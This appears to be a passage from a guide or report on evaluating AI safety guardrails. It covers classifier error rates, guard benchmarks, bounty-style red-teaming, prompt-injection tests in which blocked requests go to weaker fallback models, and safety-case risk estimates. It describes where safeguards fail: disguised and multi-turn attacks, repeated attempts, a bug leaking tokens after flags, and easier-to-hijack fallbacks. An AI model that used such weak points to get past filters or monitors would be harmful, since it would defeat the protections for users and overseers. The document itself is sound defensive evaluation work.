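The detection rate is also known as recall, and the miss rate is 100% minus the detection rate.

Suppose Marlow handles 10 million exchanges a month, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier detects 95% of the harmful ones and flags 0.05% of the harmless ones. It correctly flags 95 exchanges and wrongly flags about 5,000 (0.05% of 9,999,900). Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 95 ÷ 5,095, or about 2%.

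Moving the threshold changes both kinds of error. The rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 80% | 0.01% | 80 | About 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 0.45 | 95% | 0.05% | 95 | About 5,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.30 | 99% | 0.5% | 99 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |

Marlow's scope allows the exchange classifier to miss up to 5% of harmful answers and block up to 0.5% of harmless ones, so both lower thresholds pass. But lowering the threshold from 0.45 to 0.30 catches only four more harmful exchanges and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones. The company has to decide whether catching those four is worth the extra blocking, much as Anthropic did when it set Fable 5's safety margin.

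Whether 2% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If Marlow sends flagged requests to its fallback model, about 1 in 2,000 harmless exchanges gets a weaker answer, which most users would tolerate. If it automatically bans the accounts, it will punish thousands of innocent people each month. Low precision matters least when a flag only triggers a second check. In the shadow trial by Cunningham and colleagues, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged only 0.05%, so the classifier cleared about 99% of what the probe sent it.

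That 0.05% is a flag rate, which includes any harmful requests the system caught. It is close to the false-positive rate if almost all traffic is harmless, but it doesn't measure how many harmful requests the system missed.

Precision on a test set can be very different from precision in use. If Marlow's testers used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, the same classifier would correctly flag about 950 harmful examples and wrongly flag 0.5 harmless ones on average. Its precision would be 99.9%, compared with 2% on real traffic. Its F1, a common score equal to 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate), would be 0.97 on the test set and 0.04 on Marlow's traffic. Detection and false-positive rates are more useful because they don't depend on the proportion of harmful examples, although they do depend on how difficult the examples are.

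### Results for each kind of example

An overall score can hide serious weaknesses. The table shows error rates on cybersecurity requests for two classifiers tested by Kramár and colleagues, the probe they selected for further experiments and Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions to detect attacks.

| Examples | Error measured | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | False positives | 0.7% | 0.3% |
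| Borderline short prompts | False positives | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Borderline conversations | False positives | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks | Misses | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | Misses | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks that another model had disguised | Misses | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, but its overall weighted error was only 2.64%. That score gives the most weight to false positives on ordinary traffic, which is reasonable for choosing a threshold but makes the score a poor summary of security.

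Borderline sets can also show which users will get the most false positives. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which is written for experts. A company that tested only everyday chats would have missed the effect on working chemists. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues attributed the mistakes to the classifiers' limited understanding of chemistry.

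A detection rate without a false-positive rate is hard to interpret, since a classifier that blocked everything would detect 100% of attacks. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the company's monitoring system detected 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so the system may do better on typical misuse. The card gives no matching false-positive rates, so readers can't tell how many harmless requests OpenAI also blocks.

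To compare classifiers fairly, testers can set them all to the same false-positive rate and then count misses. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They replayed about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work they had kept out of the training data. The best probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks. It did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but flagged more harmless scientific requests, even though both had the same false-positive rate on WildChat.

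If a classifier reads an answer as it appears, testers should also record when it intervenes, because an ordinary detection rate counts a late stop as a success. Lenin and colleagues point out that such a classifier can stop a harmful answer only after the user has read the dangerous part, or stop an answer that would have remained safe.

### Ten guards on public and new prompts

Developers who don't want to train a classifier can download one, and they often choose by its score on public test sets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested whether such scores predict performance on unfamiliar prompts. Young ran ten downloadable guards on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 of them from public collections. Young wrote the other 145 for the study, most of which presented harmful aims as ordinary business or research.

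Accuracy here means the share of all prompts, harmful and harmless, that a guard labelled correctly. Young reported separate results for nine of the guards, and all nine did worse on the new prompts.

| Guard | Developer | Accuracy on public prompts | Accuracy on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Alibaba | 91.0% | 33.8% |
| WildGuard-7B | Allen AI | 87.1% | 41.5% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | IBM | 84.8% | 46.9% |
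| ShieldGemma-2B | Google | 66.2% | 27.6% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | NVIDIA | 64.8% | 24.1% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | Meta | 60.9% | 51.0% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Google | 57.5% | 29.7% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | IBM | 56.2% | 49.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | Meta | 51.1% | 24.8% |

The tenth, a community version of LlamaGuard with 7 billion parameters, had the lowest overall accuracy, at 38.0%.

Some of these drops come from the mix of prompts. About 38% of the public prompts were harmless, compared with 7% of the new ones, so a guard that allows nearly everything will do much better on the public set. LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, allowed 97.3% of harmless prompts and caught 21.8% of harmful ones over the whole test. If it had performed at those rates on both sets, its accuracy would still have fallen from about 51% to 27%, almost as much as it actually fell. By the same calculation, Qwen3Guard's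 accuracy would have fallen only from about 86% to 83%, so most of its actual drop must come from failing to catch the new harmful prompts.

Some of the labels are also debatable. One of Young's examples of a new attack is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access). Many companies would want a guard to allow that question. The people who labelled the new prompts agreed closely with each other, but the guards' own policies may differ from their labels on which prompts to block.

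The new set was also small, with a margin of error of 8.2 percentage points, and contained only single messages in English. These limits make the ranking on new prompts unreliable, but they can't explain a fall from 91.0% to 33.8%.

Developers would learn more from a guard's detection and false-positive rates on new prompts than from the gap between its performance on public prompts and on new ones. Young argues that the main measure of a guard should be how well its performance carries over to new prompts, but a guard that blocked half of all prompts at random would do equally badly on both sets and have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap partly because it did poorly on the public prompts.

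Two guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of giving a verdict, Nemotron-Safety-8B in 13.6% of its responses and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B in 11.1%. In a typical product, users would not see the guard's answer, but the filtering software would have no verdict to act on. Testers should count these cases separately and check whether the live system then allows or blocks the request. They should also give the guard the exact instructions it gets in the live system, because ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% when Young tried seven versions of the instructions.

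### Why public test sets overstate performance

Anyone can train a guard on public test prompts, even by accident, and the guard may then score well because it has already seen them. Young suspected this but could not prove it. A guard can also score too well on prompts it has never seen if it has learned to identify which collection they came from.

If all the harmless emails in the training data come from one company's archive, a classifier can learn that anything formatted like those emails is safe. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) demonstrated this problem with 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 examples. Some of the datasets were entirely malicious and others entirely harmless, so recognizing one of these datasets was enough to label its examples. A classifier could identify an example's dataset 96.6% of the time.

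Fomin then trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and tested them in two ways. The standard test used new examples from the same datasets as the training examples. The stricter test used a dataset left out of training, and Fomin repeated it with each dataset left out in turn. The AUC, which is the probability that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996 in the standard test and 0.912 in the stricter one. The chance of ranking a pair wrongly therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

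The gap remained when Fomin looked only at datasets containing both harmful and harmless examples, so separating the two by source is only part of the problem. Standard remedies such as rebalancing the training data didn't close it. Marlow's testers could use the stricter method by keeping one whole source, such as a bank's collection of real scam messages, for testing only.

A guard's results can vary greatly between test sets. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) ran fifteen guards through the same tests and reported both kinds of error. The team had its own guard to promote, but less reason to favour one rival over another. Llama-Guard-3-8B missed 43% of harmful examples in one set and 38% in another, compared with 78% in Young's study. Each figure applies to a particular collection of attacks, so none is the guard's general miss rate.

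The developers also noted that the training data for NVIDIA's Nemotron guard may have overlapped with Aegis 2.0, a public test set. The guard's F1 score for prompts was 0.87 on Aegis 2.0, but 0.68 and 0.71 on two other sets.

*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 18 guards, found that PolyGuard-8B was among the best balanced on prompts. It missed 9.58% of unsafe prompts and blocked 9.11% of safe ones. At that false-positive rate, it would block about 911,000 of Marlow's harmless exchanges each month. The real number would probably be lower, since safe prompts in a safety benchmark tend to be harder to classify than ordinary requests. A company can learn the real rate only by testing the guard on its own traffic.

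### Speed, diagnosis and repetition

Testing a guardrail by itself is fast. Llama-Guard-3-8B took a median of 63 milliseconds per request in the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* comparison. At that speed, it could label 10,000 examples one at a time in about ten minutes. Developers can try several versions of a classifier in a day and send only the best to human red-teamers.

These tests also help locate a failure. Suppose an attacker gets a bank-impersonation message from Marlow. Testers can replay the saved exchange through the exchange classifier. If the classifier allows the exchange, they need to retrain it or change its threshold. If the classifier blocks the exchange, the fault is probably elsewhere, perhaps in software that cut off a long conversation before passing it to the classifier. Lenin and colleagues attack their input and output guards together every week and assign each successful attack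 to the guard that should have stopped it.

Because the tests need few resources, developers can repeat them after every update. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) did this with a guard that was repeatedly updated in production, testing it on six new threats with real traffic held out of training. It also used six public benchmarks to check whether learning about the new threats had made the guard worse at its general work. Public test sets are more useful for detecting this kind of decline than for predicting performance, because a sudden drop is a warning even if the original score was too high.

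### Refusals, conversations and useful answers

A guardrail's score does not include the main model's own refusals. OpenAI evaluated its reasoning monitor separately for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, and both times found it comparable to the one for GPT-5.5. But according to OpenAI's card for Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 5.8% of a fixed set of jailbreak attempts on high-risk biology, while Astra resisted 97.3%. An attack that got past the monitor would therefore have been much more likely to succeed against Sol than against Astra, unless the attacks that get past the monitor are also the ones that work on Astra.

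Saved examples also can't fully replace a live conversation. Testers can include whole conversations. Kramár and colleagues did, and their probe missed about three times as many attacks in conversations as in short prompts. But a saved conversation stays the same, while a real attacker can see which message failed and try another.

A miss also doesn't necessarily mean that the attacker got anything useful. In Marlow's monthly traffic, the classifier missed five harmful exchanges. If those five had been requests screened by an input classifier, the model might have refused three and written an unconvincing message for the fourth, leaving one user with a usable scam. The harm from a false positive is also uncertain, because a user whose cover letter triggers the classifier may still get a good one from the fallback model.

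## Testing the complete system

Tests of separate layers can't replace a test of the complete system, because they don't measure how often one attack gets past all the layers or how the layers affect each other.

### Why miss rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose Marlow, the hypothetical writing assistant, has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, and either one can block a request. Together they miss 1% of attacks if their errors are independent (10% × 10%), and 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks. To find the real figure, testers run the same attacks past both filters and count the overlap:

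Combined miss rate = first filter's miss rate × second filter's miss rate on the attacks that the first one missed

If two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 attacks, and 40 of those attacks get past both, the second filter misses 40% of what the first lets through. The combined miss rate is then 4%.

Filters often share blind spots, especially when trained on the same examples. When Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attacks from human red-teamers, the scores of two separate language-model classifiers agreed more closely than those of a probe and a classifier. Pairing the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two classifiers. The researchers tuned each pair on the same attacks they used to test it, so the measured gains may be slightly too large.

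Overlap between filters' mistakes weakens security, but it also means fewer harmless requests are blocked. If two filters each block 0.1% of harmless requests, together they block 0.2% when they never block the same request and 0.1% when they always do. A company that chooses filters with different weaknesses therefore tends to get better security but also more false positives.

The arrangement of the filters also affects how many attacks get through. In a two-stage system such as Fable 5's cybersecurity guardrails, an attack that the first filter misses never reaches the second. If each filter independently missed 10% of attacks, the first would miss 10% and the second would miss a tenth of the remaining 90%, so the system would miss 19% in total. Developers therefore give the first filter a low threshold for flagging.

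Cunningham and colleagues' newest system also combines the probe's and classifier's scores for any exchange that the probe flags, giving the probe's score slightly more weight. A high probe score can therefore block an exchange that the classifier alone would have allowed. Testers have to measure the combined miss rate directly, because they can't predict it from the miss rate of either part.

A guardrail's contribution also depends on the model behind it. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports tests of prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack a model. The security company Gray Swan gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, first with an older version of the attacker and then with a stronger one.

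Against the stronger attacker, probes that look for injected instructions cut the attack success rate on Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, a reduction of 80%. On Sonnet 5, the rate fell only from 19.47% to 15.76%. Assuming the same 80% reduction for Sonnet 5 would have given an estimate of about 4%, roughly a quarter of the measured rate. Sonnet 5 may already have resisted most of the attacks that the probes can catch, or the probes may work less well on that model.

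### Repeated attempts

A low attack success rate gives little protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1% per attempt, that chance is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

Account bans help by limiting the number of attempts. If Marlow banned each attacking account after 20 attempts, an attacker with one account would succeed about 18% of the time. An attacker with four accounts would have 80 attempts and succeed about 55% of the time.

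But real attempts are rarely independent. Gray Swan's older attacker succeeded in 9.26% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 without the injection probes. If each attempt had independently had that chance of success, the probability of a scenario withstanding all 200 attempts would have been about 4 in a billion, but 9 of the 40 scenarios withstood them all. Some scenarios were very vulnerable and others hardly at all, so testers should report the share of scenarios broken as well as the share of successful attempts.

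A scenario that withstands one attacker may still fall to another. The stronger version of Gray Swan's attacker broke 38 of the 40 scenarios.

Attackers also learn from their failures. Anthropic has an internal test in which a helpful-only model plays the attacker and can call the guarded model up to 400 times. The attacker can see when the guardrails block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. An automatic check then determines whether the attack achieved its goal, such as copying data out of a simulated system. The test measures the chance of success within a fixed number of calls, which is more informative than the chance per message when the attacker can adapt.

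### How a human red-team exercise works

Anthropic's researchers have used much the same procedure for human red-teaming since their first exercise on classifiers. They give every participant the same harmful questions, and a jailbreak has to work on several of them. A model without safeguards answers the questions first, and a language model uses those answers to write a checklist for each question. A participant's jailbreak passes on a question if the answer it produces scores at least half as high as the answer from the model without safeguards.

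Sharma and colleagues ran the original exercise on an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, which Anthropic trains on examples generated from written rules. They invited 405 people through the bug-bounty company HackerOne. Participants tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak.

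Nobody got passing answers to all ten questions. When the researchers required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, nobody answered more than six. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of roughly 3,200 to 7,400. But these early classifiers refused far more harmless requests than later versions did, so the exercise was a poor guide to the security of a product that people would want to use.

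One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after each flag. A test of the classifier alone would have counted those flags as successes. Cunningham and colleagues also found software faults that worked as jailbreaks, and concluded that developers need to test the system end to end.

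In their own exercises, Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and paid participants according to how many of them a jailbreak got the system to answer. The maximum payment was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign. Participants reported how long each attack took to develop, and the researchers counted the requests they sent. The researchers included only participants who had more than 5% of their requests refused by the classifiers, because others might have been using their access for ordinary work. Counting harmless requests as failed attacks would have made the system look more secure.

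Testers should also record the model's settings. Gray Swan found that it had mislabeled some earlier results for Anthropic's models. A change in the API's defaults had turned on extended thinking, in which the model reasons before it answers, during runs that were meant to have it off.

Even with a clear goal, people can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. The contractor Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's card, one involved only work that Anthropic's policy permits, and six produced no working exploit. The other four produced an exploit with the help of a weaker model. Anthropic has an interest in treating such cases as failed attacks, so testers should agree on what counts as success before they begin.

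The four successful sessions are hard to classify because a real attacker can combine products too. A test that allows only one product would count them as failed attacks, even though the testers got working exploits. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. Testers could check this by giving a weaker model the same tasks and the same amount of human effort.

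### Four systems and very few successes

Cunningham and colleagues applied their procedure to four guardrail systems in turn. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got passing answers to at least six of the eight questions. The table adds a 95% interval for each discovery rate, calculated assuming that discoveries occur independently and at a constant rate per request.

| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team requests | Discoveries per million requests (95% interval) | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
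|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0 to 32.0) | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32.0) | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 20.5) | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28.1) | 3.5% | 0.050% |

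The discovery rate for the newest system is about a quarter of the rate for the oldest, but the newest system's rate is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally secure, a result at least this favourable to the newest would still occur about 15% of the time. If the newest system's true rate is 5 per million, the researchers would need about 2 million requests to expect ten discoveries, ten times as many as they collected.

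Combining the three newer systems gives stronger evidence of some improvement. Together, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 requests, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest system. If all the systems were equally secure, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur about 4% of the time. The comparison supports the researchers' view that an exchange classifier is harder to fool than separate input and output classifiers, but it can't show which of the three newer systems is best.

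These intervals understate the uncertainty because the exercises differed in more than the guardrails. The guarded models also changed, though Cunningham and colleagues considered the effect minor. Before testing the third system, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants practice questions with checklists, and stopped counting participants' requests against a limited credit.

Some of these changes probably helped the attackers, which would make the later systems' low rates more impressive. Others could have lowered the rates artificially. Participants who can send requests freely may send more of them for each vulnerability they find. The researchers also cut the rewards for attacks that got answers to fewer questions, which may have discouraged people from submitting a jailbreak that worked on six of the eight questions.

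Discovery times don't settle the ranking either. Four attacks got the oldest system to answer all eight questions, and participants took an average of 27 hours to find them. Only one attack got all eight answers from the system with the single exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. The only high-risk vulnerability in the newest system took 30 hours to find. These times are participants' own estimates, and the last two are each based on a single attack.

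The figures for computing power and refusals are much more reliable because they don't depend on rare discoveries. The newest system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of the single exchange classifier, but it refused slightly more real traffic than the two systems before it. Anthropic had good reason to adopt the newest system even if it was no more secure than those two.

The bounty drew 569,000 requests and offered a top prize of $35,000, but no participant found a universal jailbreak of the third system, which used two exchange classifiers in stages. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak therefore shows only that its participants didn't find one with the methods they tried, and better-equipped attackers may still succeed.

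Stopping known attacks is even weaker evidence. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a 71% attack success rate against a pipeline of classifiers that had stopped every standard attack on the same set of requests.

### An automated comparison of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

Human red-teamers are too expensive to cover thousands of different requests, so some testers use a language model as the attacker. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) used this method to compare Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through an API, with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including cybersecurity, fraud and child safety.

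Five models from different companies judged each apparent success, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful. Two kinds of attack covered every request on both models, with 15,652 attempts on each model in total. These attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 2.72% on Fable 5.

These rates depend heavily on how many of the five judges had to agree. If one vote had been enough, the rates would have been 10.39% and 4.45%, and if the vote had to be unanimous, 1.37% and 0.82%. Fable 5 did better under every voting rule, so the ranking is more reliable than the rates. The judges saw only attempts that another model had flagged as successful, so the study may have missed some jailbreaks. People checked only small samples of the judges' decisions.

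Much of Fable 5's advantage came from answering less often. It replied to 56.1% of the attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0%. One kind of attack repeatedly revised its prompts in response to the model's answers, and among its attempts that received a reply, the success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. Fable 5 remained much stronger against the other kind, which made a single attempt at persuasion. The success rates there were 0.7% for Fable 5 and 3.1% for Opus 4.8.

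A missing reply could come from a guardrail or from the model's own refusal, and the study doesn't separate them. Both protect users equally, so a test of the complete system should count both. But the distinction matters when the company changes a guardrail. If classifiers caused most of the missing replies, loosening the classifiers could remove much of Fable 5's advantage against the attacks that revised their prompts.

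### Attacks that succeed on the fallback model

When a guardrail sends a request to a fallback model, an attacker gets a second chance against different weights. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 was its first to include this handover in prompt injection tests. The table compares attempts that reached a fallback model with those that Fable 5.1 answered itself, all without the injection probes. The approximate success rates are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

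| Test | Share answered by a fallback model | Success rate on fallback | Success rate on Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | About 88% | 0 of 2,826 |
| Web browsing | 16% | About 12% | About 0.9% |
| Fixed attacks from public competitions | 23% | 0.06% | 0.07% |

In both coding tests, every successful attack ran on Opus 4.8, the fallback for cybersecurity. In the browsing test, 21 of the 29 successful attacks ran on fallback models, 20 of them on Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked all 29 by hand and found that they were in low-severity scenarios.

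The victim of prompt injection is usually an ordinary user whose AI agent reads a malicious file or page. In these tests, a classifier meant to stop people from misusing Fable 5.1 often moved such a user's work to a model that was easier to hijack. Testing only the classifier or only Fable 5.1's weights would not have revealed this. Anthropic says it is working to improve how its classifiers interact.

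The figures don't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks that reached Opus 4.8. The cybersecurity classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it may have left the model with the easier ones. To find out, testers would have to run the same attacks on Fable 5.1 with that classifier switched off.

The origin of the attacks may also have made Opus 4.8, the fallback model, look worse. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and Anthropic developed the browsing attacks against Opus 4.7, the immediate predecessor of Opus 4.8. Attacks that work on one model may work especially well on a closely related one. Real attackers can also practise on older models, so the weakness still matters.

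The competition attacks show that a fallback doesn't always weaken the system. Only one of 1,653 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8, so it made little difference which model answered. Fable 5's results on the same benchmark were similar, even though 60% of the attempts against it reached a fallback model.

A fallback can also make the product more willing to help with misuse. Anthropic ran about 720 automated investigations of the complete product and found that it behaved slightly worse than Mythos 5.1, which has no fallback. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. But they are less capable, so their help may be less useful to an attacker. Testers should therefore count how often a fallback model complies and also grade the content of its answers.

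Marlow's testers could combine the two routes in one calculation:

Overall success rate = (share handed to the fallback × success rate there) + (share answered by the main model × success rate there)

Suppose the guardrails send 80% of attacks to Marlow Mini, which gives harmful help 5% of the time. The main model handles the rest and gives harmful help 1% of the time. The attacks' overall success rate is 4.0% + 0.2%, or 4.2%. If Marlow refused the blocked requests instead, the rate would be 0.2%, but users would get no answer when a classifier wrongly blocked a harmless request. The company could keep the fallback to Marlow Mini for topics with many false positives and refuse outright where even weak help would be dangerous.

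This calculation needs a separate handover rate for each kind of attack, because the rate varies widely. In the older coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 99% of the requests to Fable 5 that received a valid response, but only 60% of the competition attacks on Fable 5 reached a fallback model.

Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 still sends blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Its guardrails block fewer requests than those of Fable 5.1, so fewer ordinary conversations should reach the weaker models. The effect on attacks is harder to predict, because attacks that the guardrails no longer block reach Fable 5.2, a new model with its own weaknesses.

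## Judging whether the guardrails are strong enough and repaired fast enough

Suppose a test of the complete system shows that a skilled attacker needs 40 hours to get past the guardrails. To decide whether to release the model, the developer also needs to know how many attackers would give up before then, and what would happen if someone published a method that worked in minutes. In May 2025, Clymer and colleagues worked through both questions in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer, its assistant and the risk figures in their paper are hypothetical. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the method as one of several possible approaches.

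### Measuring the delay

The hypothetical developer's tests show that, without safeguards, its assistant could give meaningful help to a novice trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer therefore can't argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous, and has to show that the safeguards keep the risk low. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt as a project of more than two weeks.

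Experts on the threat write a set of requests that a novice would make at each stage of the project, and red-teamers try to get the guarded assistant to answer them. The red-teamers can reword the requests, split them up and try them in any order. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the helpful-only model gives).

This produces a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they had got answered after each hour. The developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the hours tested. Extending them can be risky, because a red-teamer might make no progress for 50 hours, then find a universal jailbreak and get every request answered at once.

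Progress was less sudden in a public challenge described in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Four people got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, after an average of 50 hours. After the seventh answer, they still needed at least three hours to get the last one. If every further question took three hours, 100 questions would take more than 300 hours, but eight questions are too few to show that further ones would take that long.

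### Testing account bans and patching separately

In the main test, each account ban becomes a time penalty. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account. Suppose a red-teamer gets 30 requests answered in 40 hours and would have been banned five times. If a new account takes six hours to get, the adjusted time is 40 + 5 × 6 = 70 hours.

The second team can't use illegal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, so experts estimate how much time those methods would save. The developer can reuse the six-hour figure as long as the identity checks stay the same. But the developer would still have to repeat the main test for a new classifier, because it may flag more or fewer requests, which would change the number of bans.

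The estimate counts bans only as lost time and ignores the fear of arrest. The hypothetical developer reports the worst cases to the authorities, which might deter someone who would willingly spend another six hours on a new account. Leaving this out makes the estimate more cautious, but six hours per account would be too high for a criminal who can buy 50 accounts at once.

In the example, the developer retrains its models every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer who found a universal jailbreak could use it on the whole set of requests before the next update, but experts judge that a novice would benefit from at most three answers a day. So in the test, the developer patches after 24 hours or three answered requests, whichever comes first.

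If red-teamers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer gets few chances to test patching. Clymer and colleagues suggest making several edited versions of each jailbreak and giving them to different red-teamers. The developer can then see how much each person achieves before patching stops them, without waiting for more discoveries.

The 24-hour schedule is ambitious because it covers the main model as well as the classifiers, and a developer could hardly retest the main model fully every day. Daily updates are more realistic for the classifiers alone.

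### Turning delay into risk

The paper calls its method of estimating risk an uplift model, because it estimates how much the assistant adds to the risk that already exists. Its central equation is:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

The terms are:

- r: the number of harmful requests that the attacker has had answered
- Q: the number of requests a day that the attacker would make to an assistant without safeguards, so r/Q is the time needed in days
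- E(r): the additional days spent evading safeguards to get those r answers
- p_pre(t): the probability that an attempt lasting t days succeeds with an assistant that has no safeguards
- p_post(t): the same probability with safeguards in place

In this model, safeguards make answers take longer to get, but an attacker who still gets them is just as likely to succeed. Safeguards therefore reduce risk only when attackers stop before they have what they need.

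Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and can make 10 requests a day. Without safeguards, this takes 10 days. If the guardrails add 60 days, the attacker needs 70 days to reach the same point, so p_post(70) = p_pre(10). If the time attackers persist follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, the share still trying after t days is e^(−t/30). The guardrails then reduce the share of attackers who persist long enough to get all 100 answers from about 72% to about 10%.

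To calculate the yearly risk, the developer multiplies the expected number of attempts (a), the expected damage from a success (D) and the average probability of success:

R_post = aD ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

Here, f(t) describes how attackers' total time is distributed. The developer then repeats the calculation for a world without the assistant, using p_none, and subtracts the result. The paper's printed equation for that world uses p_pre, but under its definitions it should use p_none. With p_pre, the subtraction would compare the assistant with and without safeguards instead of measuring how much risk the assistant adds.

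To continue the example, suppose novices make 20 attempts a year. Each has no chance of success until the attacker has the equivalent of 100 answers, and a 10% chance after that. Without the assistant, gathering the same information takes 90 days. (The example ignores the paper's two-week minimum.)

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who last long enough | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
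| No assistant | 90 | 5% | 0.10 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 10 | 72% | 1.43 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 70 | 10% | 0.19 |

The guarded assistant adds about 0.09 successes a year, compared with 1.33 for the unguarded one. If the limit were 0.1 additional successes a year, the developer could deploy the guarded assistant.

That decision depends heavily on how long attackers persist. If they persisted for 90 days on average, the same guardrails would let the assistant add about 0.18 successes a year, nearly twice the limit. The red-team results would be the same in both cases, because red-teaming measures how long an attack takes, not how long a real attacker would keep trying.

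The 60-day delay is also longer than some published tests suggest. AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, although the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models. If a novice needed 10 times the expert's 7 hours, or 70 hours, and worked eight hours a day, the delay would be about nine days. In the example, 54% of attackers would then last long enough to get all their answers, so the guardrails would stop only about a quarter of those who would otherwise have done so.

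The equation also gives a strange result when guardrails are very strong. If they added 100 days, an attacker using the assistant would need 110 days, longer than without it, so the equation would show the assistant reducing the total risk. But the attacker would probably stop using it, so the developer should count its contribution as zero.

### Deciding whether to deploy

The hypothetical developer releases the assistant only if the estimated added risk is below its limit. After release, red-teamers keep looking for weaknesses and can search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker might. If the developer expects the risk to exceed the limit, it has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

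Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they use a simulation to check whether it is short enough for their example. In the simulation, novices start projects at random times, and then a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Those partway through a project keep their progress and continue at the faster, unguarded pace. The estimated risk crosses the limit three months after the jailbreak appears, so a correction within one month comes in time.

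The three-month margin comes from the example's assumptions about how long projects take and how persistent attackers are. The simulation also assumes the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts. If a widely shared jailbreak attracted new attackers, the risk could cross the limit sooner. A real developer would need to simulate the threat it faces, including a surge in attempts, before allowing itself a month to repair its guardrails.

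### The race between repair and harm

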